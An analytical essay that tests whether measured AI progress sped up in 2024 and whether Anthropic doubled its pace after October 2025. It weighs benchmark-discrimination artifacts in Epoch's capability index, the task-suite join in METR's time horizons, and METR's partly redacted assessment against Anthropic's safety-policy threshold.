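The figure of 1.5 is less certain. Lewis compared simple averages before and after the start of 2024, and looked up some of the release dates himself. He also points out that most of the scores come from recent models. Many older benchmarks are too easy for these models, so scores bunch near the ceiling and the fit may underestimate the benchmarks' discrimination. The pattern also has clear exceptions. ARC-AGI, from 2019, has a higher discrimination (0.21) than WeirdML, from 2025 (0.08).

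### When the index corrects for sharper tests

Suppose capability rises by 10 points a year, an old benchmark has a discrimination of 0.10, and a new one has 0.15. Near the middle of its range, the old benchmark's score rises from 38% to 62% in a year, and the new one's from 32% to 68%. An analyst who assumed that both had a discrimination of 0.10 would convert the new benchmark's gain into 15 points of capability and wrongly report a 1.5-fold speed-up.

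The ECI doesn't rely on this assumption. It estimates each benchmark's discrimination from the scores, so sharper tests alone don't bend the ECI. Suppose two models with capabilities of 130 and 140 take an old benchmark of difficulty 120 and a new one of difficulty 140. They score 73% and 88% on the old benchmark, and 18% and 50% on the new one. In log-odds, the gain is 1.0 on the old benchmark and 1.5 on the new one, so the new one's estimated discrimination is 1.5 times as high. When a later model scores 82% on the new benchmark, another gain of 1.5, the index correctly rises by 10 points.

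The correction works only if some models have taken both the old and new benchmarks. If the old benchmark had only old models and the new one only new models, slow progress on a test that is sensitive to small differences in ability would produce the same scores as fast progress on a less sensitive test. The ECI's data overlap only partly, and the shared models often score near the ceiling of the old tests and the floor of the new ones, where scores are least informative.

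The fit also includes a penalty that pulls discriminations towards zero. Without it, Lewis finds that newer benchmarks are about 2 times as sharp as older ones, rather than 1.5 times. If 2 is the true ratio, the index overstates progress on the newer benchmarks by a factor of 2/1.5, or about 1.33. Epoch's estimated speed-up would then shrink from 1.85 times to about 1.4. This is a rough upper estimate of the penalty's effect, since estimates without a penalty are noisier and Lewis thinks the penalty is probably too mild to matter much.

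Lewis's deeper objection is that the correction assumes the same S-shaped curve for every benchmark. Suppose two models known to be 10 points apart score 12% and 27% on a new benchmark. The log-odds rise by 1, which implies a discrimination of 0.10, so a model another 10 points better should score 50%. But if many of the tasks are about equally hard, models may start to pass them all at once, and the third model might score 62%. The log-odds would then rise by 1.5, and the index would show a gain of 15 points instead of 10. A full fit would reduce this error by adjusting the other values too. For this to explain the 2024 break, many new benchmarks would need curves that steepen in the same way.

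Ho and colleagues tried a different curve, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about as well (R² of 0.868, compared with 0.864). They don't report whether the speed-up still appears with this curve. Their simulations can't show whether it does either, because the simulated benchmarks get steadily harder but, as described, have no trend in discrimination.

Newer benchmarks may also measure different skills. Suppose models gain 5 points a year in knowledge and 15 in reasoning. Scores rise by 10 points a year on old benchmarks, which test both skills equally, and by 15 on new ones, which test only reasoning. Comparing the scores of models tested on both kinds makes the new benchmarks look 1.5 times as sharp, so the index still rises by 10 points a year. Now suppose reasoning starts to improve by 20 points a year and knowledge stops improving. The average of the two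 skills still grows by 10 points a year, but an index that relies on the new benchmarks rises by 20/1.5, or 13.3.

In this example the index mismeasures overall ability, but progress in reasoning has sped up. The new mix of tests produces a break only because the relative rates of progress across abilities have changed too. This version of Lewis's argument is plausible, and if it is right, the speed-up is real but narrow.

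### The join in METR's task suite

METR gives models a common set of tasks, so the wave of new benchmarks in 2024 didn't directly affect the time horizon. According to Lewis, the join in the suite lies between Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), which make up roughly the shortest quarter of the tasks, and Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks (HCAST), which make up most of the rest.

The horizon trend bends upward if difficulty for the models rises more slowly with human time after the join. Suppose capability grows by one unit a year, and each doubling of human time adds 0.6 units of difficulty among the short tasks and 0.4 among the long ones. The horizon then doubles about 1.7 times a year before the join and 2.5 times a year after it. Sharper discrimination alone doesn't lengthen a horizon, because a steeper curve can pass through the same 50% point.

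Lewis reasons that a long task resembles a chain of short ones, all of which must succeed, so a small improvement on each step has a large effect on the whole. To see how much this could speed up the trend, suppose a model starts with even odds of completing one step, and the odds double every year. Its horizon, the longest chain it completes half the time, grows from 1 step to 1.7, 3.1, 5.9 and 11.4. The horizon doubles 0.77 times in the first year and 0.96 times in the fourth. Growth speeds up by about a quarter, mostly while the horizon is only a few steps long. METR's break occurred when horizons were around 20 to 30 minutes, so this effect should have been nearly complete by then.

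The mixture does distort some estimates. When Lewis counts all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks as successes, the model's horizon falls by about 25%, or 0.4 doublings, even though the change improves its record. This happens because a single curve has to fit both parts of the suite, and it fits the long tasks more closely once the short-task failures are gone. From November 2023 to November 2025, the horizon in Epoch AI's data grew by 5.1 doublings; at the pace since GPT-3, it would have grown by 3.5. If the distortion lengthened only the newest models' horizons, it would account for 0.4 of the extra 1.6 doublings.

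The timing of the break fits the join poorly. The table shows selected records on METR's older suite, using data from Epoch AI's first study.

| Model | Released | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 16% |
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 36% |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | June 2024 | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, later version | October 2024 | 53% |
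| o3 | April 2025 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 75% |

The best score had passed 25% by March 2023. It rose about 7 points a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and about 6 points a year over the next eight months. Growth sped up only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, when the best model was already far beyond the join. From November 2023 to November 2025, the score rose 17 points a year. If the join had caused the break, growth should have sped up in 2023.

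This objection is weaker for METR's newer suite, on which both versions of GPT-4 have shorter horizons. Their scores are probably closer to the join there, so the timing may fit better. But the October 2024 break that Epoch reported came from the older suite.

### WeirdML and the mathematics index

WeirdML is the only one of the four series that didn't speed up. Lewis treats it as a rough negative control because it is a single benchmark with low discrimination. If new, more discriminating tests caused the break in the other series, a series without them should show no break.

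Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML tests something companies have not trained models for. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools, while recent reinforcement learning has focused on other settings. On this account, progress sped up on the kinds of task that companies trained models for, and progress on WeirdML stayed on its old trend because its tasks are not of those kinds.

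Both accounts predict a straight line, so the WeirdML results don't favor either one. They count only slightly more against a speed-up in all abilities, because WeirdML covers such a short period before reasoning models that a break could easily go undetected.

Epoch's WeirdML index is useful because it follows models from before and after September 2024 on the same set of tasks. Ho and colleagues date WeirdML to January 2025, so the scores for the earlier group come from running old models on a newer test.

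The mathematics index supports Lewis's explanation less than he suggests. He sees a possible dose–response pattern because the index bends less than the ECI, though he admits this may be wishful thinking. The index's one benchmark from before 2024, MATH Level 5, has 30–40% lower discrimination than the others, so the newer benchmarks discriminate 1.4 to 1.7 times as strongly. That is close to the 1.5 he finds for the ECI as a whole. Since the increase in discrimination is similar, his explanation predicts that the mathematics index should bend about as much as the ECI.

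Ho and colleagues also checked whether models do better on the benchmarks that companies report. They estimated capability once from benchmarks that at least one leading company had reported and once from others, including WeirdML. Scores from the first set were 0.12 units higher, or about two months of progress at the rate since 2024, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against a speed-up confined to benchmarks that companies report. But both sets contained only benchmarks from 2024 or later, so the comparison can't show whether newer benchmarks favour newer models.

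### Reasoning and non-reasoning models of the same date

Comparing reasoning and non-reasoning models released at about the same time avoids much of the problem, because changes in the tests over the years affect both groups. The table uses scores from Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

| Reasoning model | ECI | Non-reasoning model | ECI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (September 2024) | 136.64 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (September 2024) | 132.69 | 3.95 |
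| o1 (December 2024) | 142.67 | Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 135.16 | 7.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.72 | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 133.12 | 6.60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025) | 136.19 | Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) | 135.80 | 0.39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 141.80 | GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 137.63 | 4.17 |

The DeepSeek pair is the most informative, because the company built R1 from V3 and released it 25 days later. The two models' 90% intervals don't overlap. Tests that suit reasoning models may have enlarged the gaps between paired models, but the jump in level looks real. The pairs are weaker evidence on whether growth also became faster.

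METR's series shows a different pattern. In the data from Epoch AI's first study, nine reasoning models set time horizon records between September 2024 and November 2025, and a line through them doubles every 136 days. Extended back to June 2024, the line predicts a horizon of 16 minutes. The first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model from that month, had a horizon of 19 minutes. The October version had a horizon of 29.6 minutes, against a predicted 29.7. Both versions lie on the faster line, although their intervals are wide (9 to 34 minutes for the first).

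On METR's tasks, the faster pace seems to have begun before the first reasoning models, so written-out reasoning can't be its only cause. Training for coding and tool use is a possible explanation, since it can also help non-reasoning models. On the ECI, the same two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 4.0 and 4.6 points below the reasoning line. The two series bent in the same year, but different models started the faster trend in each. This makes a single cause less likely, whether an artifact or a real change.

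Non-reasoning models also kept improving faster than Epoch AI's 6 points a year suggests. The line through the nine records after GPT-4 rises 10.8 points a year. If it is extended further into 2025, it predicts 141.3 for July and 143.5 for September. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July, scored 140.6, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September, scored 143.8, though its interval runs from 141 to 158. Neither model writes out long reasoning before answering. Epoch leaves them out of its non-reasoning line because, for simplicity, it treats every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

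### Replies to the argument

Most of the direct replies concern Lewis's broader claim that AI capability has no natural scale. One commenter on *General capability* writes that nearly everyone who works on these measures agrees with Lewis. Another thinks the ECI and the time horizon express the same quantity in different units, so linear growth in one is exponential growth in the other. If so, we should expect the two to agree, and their agreement adds little evidence that AI sped up, because both can share the same faults.

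Epoch AI's September update repeats the finding of faster growth without addressing the argument about discrimination. METR acknowledged in March 2026 that its model has many reasonable variations, and fitted some of them to see how the horizons change. This helps show how uncertain a horizon is, but a variation that keeps human time as the measure of difficulty can't test whether difficulty rises evenly across the join.

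### Analyses that could decide it

Some of the most useful checks need no new test results. For example, Epoch could refit the ECI with the straight-line curve that Ho and colleagues tried, then search for the break again. If the speed-up largely disappeared, it would depend on the assumed curve. If it remained, any explanation based on the curve's shape would need a less ordinary curve.

For the time horizon, an analyst could estimate each task's difficulty from the models' results and plot it against the time humans take. If Lewis is right, the points should rise less steeply beyond the join between SWAA and HCAST. Much of the method exists, because *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* already fits tasks and models together in a form close to the standard model in educational testing.

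Fitting a trend to HCAST alone would avoid the join. *How to game the METR plot* reports that accuracy on HCAST alone predicts the steady doubling of horizons. Lewis notes that an HCAST-only fit in METR's original paper gave a steeper trend than the full suite, as he would expect. But testing the 2024 speed-up requires checking whether the HCAST trend itself bends. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are too weak on these tasks to give a useful early trend, so the comparison would have to start with GPT-4 and would have little data from before the break.

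The direct test for the ECI is to compare trends within two fixed sets of benchmarks, one from before 2024 and one from later. A general speed-up should appear in both. If neither trend bends, the break comes from joining the sets. Lewis considered refitting the index on subsets of benchmarks but didn't, because the data are so sparse that noise could hide a real break.

Running more old models on new benchmarks would reduce that problem. Suppose testers run models spread evenly over the two years before the break and the two years after it, and the scores scatter around each trend by 4 ECI points. The chance of detecting a rise from 8 to 15 points a year is then 63% with eight models on each side and 86% with 16. Open models such as Llama 2 and Llama 3 are still available, although the frontier models of 2023 may not be. The new benchmarks would also need enough easy tasks for the old models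 to score above zero.

To see how broad the 2024 jump was, testers could run pairs of models such as DeepSeek-V3 and R1 on benchmarks from before 2024 that still have room for improvement, and on private tests of skills that companies haven't targeted. If R1's lead over V3, in units of capability, is about as large there as on the newer benchmarks, the jump was broad. If its lead is large only in mathematics and coding, the jump was real but narrow.

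## The reported doubling of progress at Anthropic since October 2025

On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. Unlike the dispute about 2024, this claim concerns a single company, and much of the evidence is confidential. Outsiders can therefore check only part of it for artifacts.

### What METR saw

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of access, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes a longer list from METR,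 which includes measurements from pretraining (the first stage of training), unreleased models' scores and forecasts for a future model.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This evidence may not be decisive, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

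*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. It also discloses that one team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague reviewed this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, though that check did not concern the pace of progress.

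### The estimates

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny gives these figures for growth since October 2025, relative to the rate between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
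| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its old rate, which is almost two years of earlier progress per year. The 95% interval reflects the uncertainty within one analysis, while the range in the second row shows how the estimate varies across analyses. The lowest estimate in that range, 1.1, is well below the interval, so the choice of method could matter more than random error.

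METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up. To explain the whole difference, its earlier growth would have to have been about 36% faster than it appears (1.9/1.4 = 1.36). Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores may be misleading and 1.9 could be more accurate than 1.4.

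### A single jump or a faster pace

Claude Mythos Preview is the obvious candidate for a single outlier. It was 5.8 points above Anthropic's old trend and came out in April 2026, almost exactly halfway through the year-long period that METR compares with the earlier one.

In a one-year series of evenly spaced models, a lasting jump in the middle steepens the fitted line by 1.5 times the size of the jump, or 8.7 points a year here. METR's later line rises by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier rate of about 15. Even if the pace was the same before and after the jump, the jump alone would raise the fitted slope from 15 to 24 points a year, or 1.6 times. That is less than 1.9 but within METR's interval.

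The best evidence that the change was more than a one-time jump comes from unreleased models. Mowshowitz accepts that a single jump at Mythos Preview, without a faster pace, could explain the public models' results, but argues that the internal models rule this out. An earlier Anthropic system card estimated a speed-up of about 1.7 times, and adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9.

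dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart with other trend lines. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before fitted the points well. When the steeper line started ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, the ratio was 1.69. Two of the internal models share their dates with public ones, and dprkay infers that they are versions of the same pretrained models. If so, they are not fully independent observations. The error bars are also wide enough that dprkay does not rule out a single straight line.

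A jump combined with a faster pace is therefore more plausible than either alone. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached 2 times that rate only recently.

### Benchmarks, contamination, harness and release selection

METR varied its analysis and got a wide range of results, which shows that the size of the speed-up can't be determined from the AECI. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Most of them are internal, so an outsider can't substitute harder ones.

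Keeping the tests internal makes their questions less likely to leak onto the web, but it doesn't stop a company from training its models on similar tasks. Such tuning would steepen the trend only if it had increased since October 2025, because a constant amount would affect both periods alike. METR suggests that Anthropic tunes its models less than its rivals do, but this comparison doesn't show whether Anthropic's own tuning has changed over time.

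Anthropic runs the internal tests, so a better harness (the software that gives a finished model its tools) could also raise the scores of new models. A bridge run on Anthropic's models from 2024 and 2025 would check this directly. Measurements from pretraining could be a useful negative control, since they don't depend on the harness. METR saw such measurements, but readers can't tell how much they changed.

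Including unreleased models means the series no longer depends only on when Anthropic chooses to release something. But it can introduce another kind of selection if the early part of the series contains only released models. If Anthropic finishes each model three months before release and progress is 15 points a year, its best internal model is almost 4 points ahead of its best public one. Adding internal models only at the end would then make a steady trend bend upward. This probably explains only a small part of the speed-up, since the estimate was already about 1.7 without the newest internal models.

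### The public index

Epoch AI's index provides a partial check, because it uses outside benchmarks and applies the same method to every company. In its data of 1 September 2026, the best reasoning models from all developers follow a single line that rises 14 points a year. The leading models of July fall about 2 points below that line when it is extended. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1, against 163.1 on the line, and Claude Opus 5 scores 161.6, against 163.7. Both gaps are within the usual scatter.

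A single line fitted to a whole series can still obscure a change in slope, so the table gives the slopes, in ECI points a year, of two lines fitted to meet on 1 October 2025. Anthropic's series starts with Claude 3 Opus and includes each later model that beat the company's earlier ones.

| Models | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's records | 13.2 | 18.5 | 1.4 |
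| Anthropic's records, without Claude Fable 5 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's records, with Mythos Preview at 159.5 | 13.1 | 22.5 | 1.7 |
| Reasoning records, all developers | 12.5 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| The same, plus GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 | 13.2 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

The first row suggests a smaller speed-up than the AECI does. With only 12 models, the 95% interval for the increase in slope is −0.5 to 11 points a year, which includes zero.

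But Epoch's data do not include Mythos Preview. Outside estimates put it on the industry's trend, which was at 159.5 when the model came out. If it were added with that score, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 would no longer be records, and the ratio would rise to 1.7. That matches the earlier AECI estimate, so one missing model may explain much of the apparent disagreement between the two indices. The AECI analysis also covers models from the autumn, which are too recent for Epoch's September data.

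The last two rows show that the industry's records are weak evidence about the past year. The records alone suggest that growth has sped up by a third, but adding the two leading models from July, neither of which set a record, removes nearly all of that increase. METR's November update on public models, by Kinniment and colleagues, also finds rapid improvement, but it uses new tasks, so its results are hard to compare with earlier rates.

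### How one company can speed up without moving the frontier

Anthropic's rate of progress can double without the industry's frontier speeding up if the company starts from behind. At the end of September 2025, its best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was 5.2 points below the industry's line, and by June 2026 Fable 5 was slightly above it. Most of Anthropic's extra growth closed this gap, while OpenAI and Google set the records.

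If the leaders gain 14 points a year and a company 5.2 points behind them gains 28, it catches up in 5.2/14 years, or about four and a half months. Until then, the speed-up doesn't change the joint frontier. Afterwards, the frontier should rise at the faster company's pace.

The autumn models are therefore a better test than the summer ones. If Anthropic's scores had kept rising after Fable 5 at 26 points a year, twice its old public rate, its best model would have reached about 173 by the end of October 2026, when the industry's line would have been at about 168. Records usually scatter around the line by 1.2 points, so a gap of 5 would be easy to see. A model close to the line would suggest that Anthropic had caught up and then slowed to the industry's pace, or that the AECI overstates its progress.

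Catching up would still be a real change at Anthropic, but only weak evidence that AI research in general had sped up.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If growth has risen to 1.9 times the old rate, an 80% share means that AI supplies 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and that progress would have sped up by 18% without it. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025.

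Training compute is the main rival explanation. It had been growing for years, so the earlier trend already includes its usual growth, and only faster growth could steepen the line. METR, which had Anthropic's internal figures, is confident that faster growth was not the cause. Mythos Preview could still have been simply a bigger model. dprkay suggests that it may have been on the compute trend while Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were well below it.

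METR's argument does not rule out the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power to test their ideas. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

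If both inputs double, progress doubles too, and labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying this share by METR's 80% gives 44% for AI, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. But a company might have bought the extra computing power only because AI could use it. In that case, the acceleration might not have happened without AI, so whether AI gets credit for the effect of the extra computing power depends on whether we are measuring only its direct contribution.

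Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes the doubling is real and estimates how much more productive Anthropic's researchers would have to be to produce it. Better software and more training compute both add to capability. If each supplied half of the earlier growth and compute's contribution stayed the same, software progress would have to triple for the total to double. If software had supplied two thirds, its progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times. She then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that software progress rises with the square root of labour. Research labour would therefore have to become 4 to 9 times as productive. She raises this to about 10 because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner.

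Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close, but self-reports are weak support. In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that such questions are hard to answer accurately.

Output figures avoid that problem but have others. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) concludes from this that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive, if a line of code is worth as much as before. Because this is a minimum, it is compatible with Cotra's figure but doesn't confirm it. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

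People still seem to matter a great deal. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life". By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes named hiring as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest.

### Anthropic's policy threshold

The size and cause of the speed-up matter because Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, the July 2026 version's threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The automation of research, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause.

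The policy refers to Anthropic's own progress, so the company could be above the threshold even if the industry frontier has no break. A one-off jump is not enough to show that the company has passed the threshold, because a jump can double the fitted slope for a year without doubling the pace of progress.

The size of the speed-up also depends on the baseline. METR compares the past year with an earlier 19-month average and warns that this earlier rate may have been unusually slow. On Epoch's index, Anthropic's models improved by 15.5 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 17% faster than Anthropic's average before October 2025. If the AECI followed the same pattern, and one year is long enough to count as a sustained rate, then progress at 1.9 times the earlier average would be only 1.6 times the fastest earlier sustained rate.

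In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

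METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The figures 1.97 and 2 are too imprecise for the difference between them to mean much.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it. Lorica (*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026) considers the central finding significant despite its limits, and notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. A sceptic can accept the filing as a forecast and still doubt that the AECI shows a doubled rate today.

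In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. It also plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The data on AI's share of research and on computing power would help show whether AI caused a speed-up. To show the size of any speed-up, Anthropic could publish scores for its old and new models on a fixed set of tests, run with the same harness.
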